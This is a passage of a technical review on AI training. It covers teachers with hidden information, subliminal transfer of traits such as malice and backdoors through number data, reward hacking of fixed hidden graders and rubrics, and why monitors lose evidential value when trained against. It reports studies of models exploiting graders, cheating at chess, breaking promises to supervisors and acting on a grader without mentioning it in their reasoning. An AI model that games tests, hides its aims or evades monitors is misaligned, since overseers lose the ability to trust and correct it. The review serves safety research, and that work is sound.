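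At each token, DemoPSD has the student follow the teacher if their probabilities are close and ignore the teacher if they are far apart, on the theory that the hidden information causes the gap. Robert and Qader report that DemoPSD beat both GRPO and SDPO while preserving the variety of the student's solutions. ADVISOR applies the same principle to robots, but it gives reward more weight wherever it gives imitation less, so the student can still discover the sign. If DemoPSD only ignored the teacher at the fork, a student that never read the sign would continue to ignore it. Ignoring the teacher works better for a language model that already hesitates, because the model keeps that habit.

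The weakness of this rule is that a large disagreement can also mean the student has made a mistake. If the student is 90% sure of a wrong sign in an equation and the teacher gives it 1%, that correction is the one most worth keeping. Kara and Ersoy instead use a critique that makes the teacher agree with the student except at mistakes, so a large disagreement is a reason to trust the teacher's correction.

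A designer could also average the teacher's probabilities over several solutions to the same problem, which would remove preferences that belong to one solution, such as its choice of method or notation. Averaging might help with a problem that Robert and Qader report from work by Nicolicioiu and colleagues. Each reference in that work was one of the student's own successful responses, so the student's common methods supplied most of the references and became more common still. The student's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Averaging wouldn't restore hesitation, however many solutions were used, because every correct solution contains the answer.

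Guobin Shen and colleagues go furthest and train the student away from the informed teacher. Alongside the ordinary GRPO reward, an extra term reduces the credit for tokens that the solution makes more likely and increases it for tokens that the solution makes less likely. This protects "wait", but it also favours mistakes, which the solution makes unlikely too, so the method depends on the reward to distinguish the two. The program switches off the extra term if the teacher's predictions concentrate on too few tokens.

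### What the student could work out

Robert and Qader conclude from robotics cases such as the camera-driven car that hidden information helps if the student can reconstruct it from what it observes when deployed, and harms otherwise. They consider this rule established for language models too, but the evidence there is weaker. The rule fits the success of step-by-step hints and aligned critiques, but not the failure of the bullet-point hints in Shrestha and Tessier's experiment. It also doesn't fit the success of solutions to the wrong problem, which no student could reconstruct.

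The rule also has to specify when the student could reconstruct the information. A student that can solve a problem works out the answer only at the end of its response, whereas the teacher has it from the first token. Until the student gets there, the teacher is certain about things that the student still has good reason to check. At the fork, the teacher's knowledge of the good exit does harm only before the student has read the sign. It would be better to tell the teacher that there is a sign, which gives the teacher a reason to read it and the student something it can copy.

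The evidence supports showing the teacher as little as possible that the student couldn't have found out by that point in the response. Hints about how to proceed are a safer first choice than the result. Before crediting a reference with an improvement, a designer should also train one student whose teacher sees no reference and another whose teacher sees a reference for the wrong problem.

Nobody has yet tested the rule directly for language models. Existing comparisons change the length, wording and content of the reference together, and nearly all of them use mathematics problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family. A direct test would first measure how often the student produces each hint on its own, and how early in its response. It would then compare hints of equal length that differ only in how often and how early the student produces them. If the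 rule is right, the best teachers should be those shown the hints that the student produces early and often.

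## Teacher traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a student model can pick up part of its teacher's hidden prompt from unrelated text, an effect they named subliminal learning. In the main version of their number-sequence experiments, the teacher's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user message) told it to love owls. The researchers discarded every response that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more often than it had before fine-tuning.

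The size of the effect varies widely. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The share of answers naming a cat rose from 2.0% to 67.7%, averaged over six runs. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the same model and found that only 6.5% of answers named a cat, though the share naming an owl rose from 1.1% to 30.7%.

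Training on numbers might change a model's favourite animal regardless of which teacher wrote them, so the experiments need a control. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from teachers with no set preference. Across five models, these students' average probability of naming the target animal rose by 0.03 percentage points, compared with 3.0 points when the teacher had a preference for that animal. These averages are low because they cover the whole of training and include animals for which the preference hardly transfers.

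Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned teachers can pass on their behaviour in the same way. When Liu and colleagues prompted a Qwen teacher to be malicious, its student, trained only on numbers, gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of test questions. The original model gave none. In the same experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 0.6%.

### How numbers can identify a prompt

The system prompt is privileged information that no single list of numbers states, and Cloud and colleagues found that language models can't work out the animal by reading the data. Yet the data as a whole identify the prompt, as Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show with a short proof. Let s\* be the teacher's prompt, and suppose someone tries to predict the teacher's responses using the original model with some other prompt s. The average loss is

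L(s) = H + E_x KL( p(· | x, s\*) ‖ p(· | x, s) )

where x is the request for numbers and H is the entropy of the teacher's responses, which doesn't depend on s. The divergence is zero when s = s\* and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. With enough data, the teacher's own prompt therefore predicts the numbers best.

Blank and colleagues found that giving the original model the cat prompt lowered its loss on the cat teacher's numbers by 0.141 nats per token, compared with giving it no prompt. For a typical response of 30 tokens, that amounts to odds of e^(30 × 0.141), or about 70 to 1, in favour of the cat prompt, though part of the gain may come from having any system prompt at all. This evidence accumulates over thousands of responses because the hidden prompt stays the same. Using it requires computing the model's probabilities, so a filter that reads the text finds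 nothing.

### A vector in place of a prompt

The proof shows that the information is in the data, but it doesn't explain why ordinary fine-tuning would extract it. Blank and colleagues propose an explanation based on a language model's activations, the long list of numbers it computes at each token and updates layer by layer. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can change the model's behaviour, for example by making it talk like a pirate. They argue that a prompt about loving cats acts much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning installs a similar vector in the student.

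They define the two vectors as average differences in activations h over many number requests x:

v_teacher = E[ h_original(cat prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x) ]

v_student = E[ h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x) ]

So v_teacher measures what the prompt changes, and v_student measures what fine-tuning changes.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered responses using rank-8 LoRA. The rank is the number of independent directions in which LoRA can change each weight matrix. During training, v_student came to point in nearly the same direction as v_teacher. In students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the cosine similarity between v_student and v_teacher stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

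The researchers then tested whether each vector was sufficient to produce the effect and whether it was necessary:

| Vector | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| v_teacher | Sufficient? Remove the cat prompt and add the vector while the model writes numbers | The student still acquires the preference |
| v_teacher | Necessary? Keep the cat prompt but remove the vector | The student acquires almost none of it |
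| v_student | Sufficient? Add the vector to the original model without fine-tuning | The model names the animal much more often |
| v_student | Necessary? Reset the student's activations along the vector to the original model's values | Over half of the acquired preference disappears |

These are strong tests because they intervene on the vectors instead of only observing them. The results were similar when the teacher wrote computer code or paraphrases instead of numbers. But the vectors don't explain everything. In Qwen, adding v_student didn't fully reproduce the student's preference, and adding v_teacher at one position in the input recovered only about a third of the full prompt's improvement in predicting numbers.

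The theory also predicts which traits transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often v_teacher made the original model name the animal and how often a trained student named it. In Qwen, the correlation between the two rates was 0.752. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect, and no student acquired those preferences. The peacock vector worked well, and although the student learned nothing in two passes through the data, it had acquired the preference after ten.

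A further experiment used vectors with random directions, which have no recognisable meaning. Students learned these too, but acquired no recognisable trait. This suggests how training on numbers can pass on a love of cats. The teacher's vector alters everything the teacher writes, including the digits it chooses. Learning to match those digits pushes the student's activations slightly towards the same vector in each update. Once the student has the vector, it also affects what the student says about animals.

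### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

Zur and colleagues proposed an earlier explanation, token entanglement. A model has far more tokens than dimensions in which to represent them, so raising the probability of one token can also raise that of an unrelated one. In their example, "owl" is entangled with "087". A teacher that loves owls would write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would also become more likely to say "owl". In support, they found that just putting "087" in a model's prompt can make it favour owls.

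But entangled tokens can't be the whole explanation. When Schrodi and colleagues removed them from the training data, the preference still transferred. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers in their data, which greatly reduced transfer even though each number appeared just as often. If the frequency of particular numbers were enough to cause transfer, shuffling shouldn't have mattered much.

Schrodi and colleagues instead point to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. Excluding these positions from the student's loss removed most of the transfer. This finding is compatible with the steering-vector theory, because divergence tokens are the part of the data that contains evidence of the teacher's preference, and the vector describes what the student learns from that evidence.

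In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared the explanations more directly. For sets of 30 colours, cities, animals or trees, they measured how much each teacher's data raised the student's probability of every answer in the set, not just the teacher's favourite. They then tested how well different measures predicted this 30 × 30 table. Across twelve settings in Qwen, the effect of adding the teacher's vector to the model correlated with actual transfer at 0.35 to 0.81, compared with −0.13 to 0.44 for two measures based on entangled tokens.

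This favours the vector, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the vector measure uses the same kind of question as the final test, whereas the token measures use only the first number after each prompt. Entanglement may also matter more for simpler traits. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* examines preferences for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions, which transferred in seven of eight models. Entanglement predicted which letters transferred most strongly, perhaps because the trait is a single token.

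### Where transfer fails

Transfer usually requires the teacher and student to come from the same original model. When Blank and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for cats, the student named cats 1.2% of the time, slightly less than before training. Changing only the size of the model also stopped transfer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher raised cat preference by 65.7 percentage points in a student of its own size, but by at most 0.7 points in the four other sizes tested. The vector theory accounts for this because different models represent cats with different vectors, so one model's numbers don't transfer the preference to another. Teachers that score a student's own answers often meet the same-origin condition because they are copies of the student.

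Traits can sometimes pass between unrelated models. Hu and colleagues used a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects existing data instead of generating it. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 740,000 pairs of better and worse answers by how well each pair agreed with a prompt for sycophancy or for malice. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs increased the chosen trait in all five models tested, four of which were unrelated to the scoring model. Real text probably contains clues that many models interpret the same way, even if people don't notice them.

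Transfer also depends on how the student is trained. Blank and colleagues found that the preference transferred with the Adam optimiser but not with plain gradient descent, even when they adjusted gradient descent to reach a similar loss. A small fraction of LoRA's weights had very large gradients, which outweighed the weak but consistent push towards the teacher's vector. Adam scales the step for each weight separately. They also found no transfer in any of three models when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

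*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports the same failure when all the weights are trained, and finds that transfer is strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Transfer also depended heavily on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one.

But the title's conclusion goes too far. Cloud and colleagues had already produced a similar effect in small image classifiers without LoRA. Hu and colleagues got stronger transfer than with standard LoRA by training only a language model's embedding matrix, which converts tokens into activations. Traits transferred this way even in two Llama models that had shown almost no transfer with LoRA. A trait may therefore fail to transfer only because of the training method, even though the data carries it.

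### Preventing and detecting transfer

Using a teacher from a different model family is the simplest precaution, though it doesn't always work and rules out many useful teachers. Yanagisawa and colleagues change the student's training instead. Their method, liminal training, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × KL(original model ‖ student)

The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to 0. Across five models trained on numbers, this schedule cut the average rise in the target preference from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. On mathematics solutions written by biased teachers, it cut the rise from 3.3 points to 0.85, while the average gain in mathematics accuracy fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. But Llama's accuracy gain shrank by 7.3 points, and Gemma still acquired a noticeable preference. Applying the penalty only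 at the end worked less well, which suggests that a trait is easier to prevent than to remove.

Unlike liminal training, Liu and colleagues' method assumes that the designer knows which trait to look for. It uses a fixed set of test questions to measure how far the student has moved towards that trait, and penalizes the student only when it leaves a narrow band around its starting point. This reduced malicious answers in Qwen from 29.5% to 6.4% without lowering accuracy on the number task. A constant KL penalty strong enough to achieve the same reduction lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

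Two other methods try to identify a trait that nobody suspected. Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, which works from the training data before any student has trained on it:

1. It finds the artificial prompt, a block of freely adjustable numbers, that best predicts the data.
2. It asks the model to put this prompt into words.
3. It searches for the wording that predicts the data best.

The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It was often right even for data that had not changed a student, which is good evidence that a trait can be present in data without transferring. SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its preference with a steering vector instead of a prompt.

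In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues examine the trained student's weights instead. For each of 12,688 English words, they measure how strongly the LoRA weight changes point in that word's direction. The teacher's trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. Near misses were close in meaning, such as "kitten" for cats. Both methods look for something that a word or short prompt can describe, and a complicated goal may not have such a description.

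### From preferences to goals

Even a simple preference can change as it passes from teacher to student. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, nearly as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). They had mainly picked up the topic of cats, not the teacher's attitude to them. The teacher's attitude had more effect in the case of the colour crimson. Students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it.

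The student can also end up with a related trait instead of the teacher's. In 75% of the cases Zhao and Zhong examined, the answer whose probability rose most was not the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher whose favourite was emerald raised the probability of "green" more than "emerald". Errors of this kind could completely change a goal, because a goal has to specify both what to affect and in which direction.

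In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex behaviour. One teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill no model could have learned from ordinary text. Another had a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. In each case, the researchers removed anything related to the task from the student's training data.

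| What the teacher did | What the student trained on | Student's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the random network's outputs | Word lists and general answers | Explained 38% of the variation | Teacher 92%; best linear formula 27% |
| Counted letters in a phrase | General answers | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Replied in French to prompts with women's names | Numbers | French in 23.5% of such replies | 0.0% with men's names |
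| Cheated in a chess game it couldn't win fairly | Numbers | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

So subliminal learning can transmit skills and conditional rules as well as preferences. A single steering vector doesn't fully explain this. The best vector the researchers could find matched the student at predicting the random network on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, it explained only 11% of the variation, while the student explained 29%.

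Only the letter-counting result in the table came from training on text alone. The other students were also trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. Without these probabilities, the student of the random-network teacher learned to answer in the right format, but its answers explained none of the variation.

Dubiński and colleagues chose these tasks as stand-ins for scheming, where a model behaves well while pursuing its own aims, and for secret loyalty to a person or government. They didn't test either directly because both are hard to produce and measure reliably. Liu and colleagues' malicious students are the closest case, but a general tendency to give harmful answers is simpler than a specific goal that a model pursues across different situations and hides when necessary.

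These experiments also don't show that a particular fact in a teacher's prompt, such as what a secret test checks, can reach the student through unrelated text. The random-network result comes closest, but the teacher had learned that secret from 50,000 examples, and the student received the teacher's probabilities. In the proof by Hu and colleagues, a prompt leaves evidence only to the extent that it changes what the teacher writes. An instruction to love cats in every answer measurably changes the numbers a teacher writes, but a fact about a test might hardly change them, in which case recovering it would take far more data.

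## What rewards reveal about a fixed hidden test

A policy can learn a secret from its rewards alone, even if no teacher or critic shares it. The secret might be a rubric, a reward model, or a test suite that a grader runs on every program the policy writes, as long as it stays the same throughout training.

### At most one bit per verdict

Let S be the secret, and let R₁, …, Rₙ be the n pass-or-fail rewards that the grader gives during training. Let U stand for everything else that affects training, such as the starting weights, the order of the tasks and the random numbers that select each token. If U is independent of S, then U and the rewards together determine the final weights W, and

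I(S; W) ≤ I(S; R₁, …, Rₙ | U) ≤ H(R₁, …, Rₙ | U) ≤ n bits

Here I is mutual information and H is entropy. The first step holds because the weights can't contain more information about S than what determines them. The second holds because the results can't give more information than their entropy, and the third because n pass-or-fail results have only 2ⁿ possible combinations.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies the same counting argument to analysts who repeatedly test ideas on one held-out dataset. If an analyst has received k bits of results, the dataset is at most 2ᵏ times as likely to mislead them as fresh data would be. For a secret test, each one-bit verdict can therefore at most double the chance of guessing the secret.

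The limit applies only if information about the test enters training through rewards alone. If an engineer looks at the test before choosing the training tasks, U is no longer independent of S. The limit is also higher for finer scores, since a whole-number mark from 0 to 100 can carry up to log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits.

### One input out of 1,024

Suppose the grader runs each program on a single secret input, chosen at random from 1,024 before training starts. The input is a 10-bit secret, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. After three verdicts, the chance of guessing the input is at most 8 in 1,024. Ten verdicts are enough to identify it if each program works on exactly half of the remaining possible inputs.

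Most verdicts carry much less than one bit. If a program passes with probability p, its verdict carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. This average reaches 1 only when p = ½. If each program works on just one input, the first verdict carries about 0.011 bits, and finding the tested input by trying them one by one takes about 512 attempts on average. If every program works on all the inputs, every verdict is a pass and the policy learns nothing about the test.

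A teacher that knows the secret input can reveal all ten bits to the student in one demonstration by writing a program that works only on that input.

A privileged critic can also exceed the limit, because its scores can take many values, not just pass or fail. Suppose it predicts 0.412 for a certain program if the secret is input 37, 0.409 if it is input 612, and a different number for every other input. The size of one update then reveals the whole secret. This can happen even if the critic meets the admissibility condition, under which its contribution to the average update is zero. The weights may therefore hold more than n bits about the secret, but on average the critic doesn't push the policy to act on them. A critic that doesn't see the secret doesn't raise the limit, because any information it has about the secret comes from the same n rewards.

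The table compares the most that each channel can carry for one response of 1,000 tokens.

| Channel | Upper limit | Average push towards using the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail reward | 1 bit | Yes, if using the secret raises the reward |
| Privileged critic as a baseline, with one 16-bit score per token | 16,000 bits | None |
| Teacher's demonstration, with 150,000 possible tokens at each position | About 17,200 bits | Yes, wherever the secret changes what the teacher writes |

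### Why the limit is weak comfort

Large training runs use so many rewards that the limit hardly restricts anything. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes a run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 responses to each, which could supply at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million responses, could have received up to 5.3 million bits. At eight bits per character, these totals equal about 6,700 and 110,000 words of English. Most rubrics and grading instructions would fit easily within the smaller total.

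A policy may not need the whole secret either. If it learns only which half of the list contains the secret input, it can ignore the 512 inputs in the other half and still pass every time.

The bits in a reward are also unusually useful. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation, which it labels speculative, for why reinforcement learning can improve a language model in as few as ten steps while supplying so little information. It suggests that every bit of reward concerns success at the task, while most of the information in ordinary text concerns details that don't affect success. If the reward comes from a hidden test, its few bits are all about what the test accepts.

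The limit also doesn't predict how quickly a policy will learn the secret. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference in a language-model judge, which added a bonus to any response with a particular feature, such as certain words or a certain layout. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight such settings. The model began to exploit the preference between steps 68 and 478 in six of them, and never did in the other two.

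The timing seems to depend on how often the feature already appeared in good answers. In the two settings where it was more common in good answers than in bad ones, exploitation began at steps 68 and 116. In the two where it was most concentrated in bad answers, exploitation began at steps 460 and 478. Training probably reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, long before the bonus itself has much effect. Six runs are too few to establish this, but in these runs a secret that fits in one short sentence took anywhere from dozens to hundreds of steps to learn.

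### What happens to the true task

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with rewards based on an incomplete hidden test suite. They used a complete suite, which did not affect the reward, to measure whether the programs worked. The pass rate on the incomplete suite rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

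Rubrics can produce the same divergence. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a weaker judge grading each answer against a fixed rubric. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers on a separate medical benchmark. The weaker judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The stronger judge can make mistakes too, but a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose.

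A more accurate judge won't necessarily help if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that improved according to strong judges using the rubric but got worse according to similar judges without it. Its answers became more complete (+1.07 points) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

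Not every fixed grader fails this way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares graders for mathematics answers by checking their rewards against those of a stronger model. A grader fine-tuned for grading became exploitable during training, while a rule-based grader and one without that fine-tuning remained stable.

These divergences show that the policies learned to get higher scores from their graders, but not how much they learned about any particular piece of hidden information. A habit of writing longer, more complete answers might raise scores on almost any rubric.

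Yue and Vance (2026) come closer to isolating the secret in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", a response that always earned half a point. One of their graders accepted wrong answers that fell within a fixed but effectively random 35% of possible answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions. The models had memorised which answers the grader accepted for each training question, and this didn't help them on new ones.

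A secret with a pattern can spread much further. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that one model answered correctly before training. Yue and Vance trained copies of this model with graders that differed only in whether they accepted or rejected those twelve answers. The model was also tested on capitals of former states that were not in the training questions. It refused to give 5% of the answers it had known if the grader accepted the twelve, and 90% if the grader rejected them. The graders differed by only one bit, and only about 490 of the run's 30,720 responses were to those twelve questions.

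### Whether models can state the grader's rules

At different points in training, Beigi and colleagues also showed their model finished programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the training grader would accept it, and why. Around step 47, the model began to identify what the grader would accept, and around step 103 it began to explain how a wrong program could pass. It didn't regularly submit such programs until about step 164.

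The model's written reasoning during training revealed less than its answers to direct questions, omitting about a third of the explanations in those answers. Some of this knowledge may predate this training, since coding models learn from a lot of text about software testing, and the questions concerned general weaknesses of the grader rather than the contents of particular tests. But the reward clearly affected this knowledge. When the researchers switched a partly trained model to random rewards, its ability to explain the weaknesses fell back towards that of an honest model.

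After training switched to the complete test suite, the share of programs that passed the old suite without solving the problem fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the model could still explain the old grader's weaknesses almost as well as before. When training returned to the old grader, regular cheating resumed after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Replacing a leaked test may therefore correct the model's behaviour without removing what it learned about the test's weaknesses.

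Models can also act on such knowledge without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. On tasks designed to bring out this behaviour, the models discussed the grader in 30–32% of their written reasoning, but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42% of cases.

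### Fresh tests and fewer results

The most direct defence is to draw a new secret for each episode. If the grader picks one of the 1,024 inputs at random each time, remembering earlier ones doesn't help. A program's chance of passing equals the share of inputs it handles, so a policy can be sure of passing only if its program handles all of them.

But the grader still draws its tests the same way each time, and the policy can learn how. Suppose the inputs always come from the same pool of 64. A policy that learns the pool can pass every test while failing on the other 960 inputs. Specifying the pool takes about 340 bits, compared with 10 for a single input, but a long training run supplies far more. Fresh tests therefore protect only to the extent that the pool covers what the designer cares about.

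*Rubric Dropout* is named after a partial version of this defence. At each step, Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria, using the same selection for every response to a prompt. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak. It fell 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria removed and 16.4 with 50% removed. The modest effect is unsurprising, because every criterion stays in the pool and still counts at many of the steps.

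Overlapping criteria also weaken the defence. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears in only one step in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's scores further.

Another defence is to release less information about a fixed test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method for machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and receive scores based on hidden answers. A team gets a new score only when a submission beats its previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it gets the old score again. With a margin of 0.01, about 2,240 bits are enough to record the results of 10,000 submissions, compared with about 66,600 bits if each one received a score rounded to two decimal places. This suits a competition better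 than reinforcement learning, where a policy would learn little if most of its responses got the same score.

### The swap test

A designer can find out whether a fixed secret has leaked by training copies of a model with different secrets:

1. Write two secrets of the same kind, such as two test suites based on the same instructions.
2. Train several copies of the same starting model with each secret, and keep everything else the same.
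3. Give all the copies the same new prompts, without a grader.
4. Ask someone who knows both secrets, but not which copy had which, to sort the copies by their behaviour.

With four copies per secret, someone who knows there are four of each has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting all eight correctly by guessing. If the sorter is right about 90% of copies over many trials, the behaviour carries at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to tell the two secrets apart.

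The test works because it compares copies trained with two different secrets, whereas the secret never changes within a single training run. The comparison also distinguishes a leaked secret from a general habit of pleasing graders, which copies trained with either secret would share.

The experiment with twelve capitals is a small swap test. Yue and Vance had only a few runs per grader, but the gap between 5% and 90% is large enough to clearly separate the two groups. The wrong prompts could easily have hidden this difference, because both groups said "I don't know" to only 6–8% of new questions overall and differed only on questions about former states. A designer should therefore choose prompts on which the two secrets would reward different behaviour. Even then, failing to tell the copies apart doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

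Training many copies of a large model is expensive, so designers may have to run the test on smaller models or a short final stretch of training. Højmark and colleagues use a less expensive variant, which changes a finished model's beliefs about its grader instead of changing the grader itself. They fine-tune one copy on invented documents that describe the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty, and another copy on documents that reverse the two. They don't state these preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the prompt as a test.

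They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. This measures how strongly a model acts on its beliefs about its grader, not whether it has learned a real secret. But a model that acts so strongly on those beliefs would probably also act on a real secret if it learned one.

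## Tests and monitors kept out of training

The surest way to stop a test from leaking through the reward is to keep its results out of the reward calculation. A held-out detector is a test or monitor for bad behaviour whose results are never used as a training signal. It might be a set of situations that tempt a model to cheat, a second language model that reviews the first one's work, or a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Because training doesn't directly reward the model for passing such a test, a pass remains evidence of good behaviour.

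### What a pass is worth

The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts a calculation that Matt MacDermott published in March 2025. In it, a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model (one with the goals its developer intended), but only 10% of them work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

Suppose the developer trains 1,000 models, each with a different idea, and tests them only at the end. Of the 100 aligned models, 90 pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A pass therefore raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%, and the developer needs 5.6 attempts on average to get a model that passes.

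Now suppose the developer penalises failing the test during training. MacDermott assumes that any misaligned model needs only a small change in its weights to pass. Training makes that change, so every model passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at 10%.

The result depends on that assumption, because if the easiest way to pass were to become aligned, training on the test would do what the developer wants. But the developer can't tell from a good score whether the model became aligned or found another way to pass. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a model several times against the same monitor, changing only the random seed. The typical suspicion score was zero at the end of every run, yet the share of responses in which the model cheated ranged from 16% to 94%.

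Keeping the test out of training has limits too. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only 2%. The calculation also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. If all the developer's ideas instead rest on one shared assumption, with a 10% chance that they all work and a 90% chance that none do, a pass on the first attempt still gives a 50% chance of alignment. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance is back at 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A developer who retries until a model passes and considers only the last result would still believe the chance was 50%.

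### Selection also spends the secret

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so a developer may prefer to adjust the one that failed. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of being aligned, and small adjustments don't change its goals. If it is aligned, it is almost certain to pass the test. If it is misaligned, each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, so the probability that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The chance that a passing version is aligned is then only 11%. Even though the test was never part of the reward, trying versions until one passed removed nearly all of the test's value as evidence of alignment.

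Blum and Hardt show that a team can raise its score in a machine-learning competition without any skill, by selecting among random submissions. When the hidden labels are yes-or-no, the team submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50% and takes a majority vote among them. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels, 400 random submissions should be enough to score about 57%, although the vote does no better than chance on any other labels.

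On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from such attacks grows with the square root of the number of submissions. With the Ladder, which withholds most scores, the guaranteed limit on the error grows roughly with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the square root by 10, but the cube root of the logarithm by only about 1.26.

Analysts can make the same mistake while trying to be careful. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes. The labels were random, so no rule could truly be more than 50% accurate. The analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a rule. Its accuracy on the held-out examples was 63%, because the analyst had already used those examples to choose the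 attributes.

Their remedy is Thresholdout, a program that tests the analyst's rules on the held-out data without giving the analyst direct access to it. If a rule scores about the same on the training and held-out data, the program returns the training score, which reveals only that the two agree. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy scores, it stops answering. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

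A similar method for yes-or-no checks gives a rough idea of how to budget a test for bad behaviour. Suppose a developer checks 100 models, learns only whether each one raised an alarm, and retires the test after the second alarm. There are 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 possible records of the results, or about 12 bits. Without a limit on alarms, the record could hold 100 bits. The risk of a misleading result can double with each bit, so the smaller record is much safer. Informal checks must also count against the budget, because the developer learns from them.

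In practice, the damage is often mild. Blum and Hardt reanalysed a photo-rating competition with 1,785 valid submissions and found that the ordinary leaderboard's errors were about as large as expected by chance. They suggest that analysts who check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are, in effect, following the Ladder.

These guarantees cover accidental agreement with a limited set of test questions, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. For example, a model that can recognise tests for cheating, and behaves well only during them, would pass any number of new ones.

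### Monitors that get worse without being used

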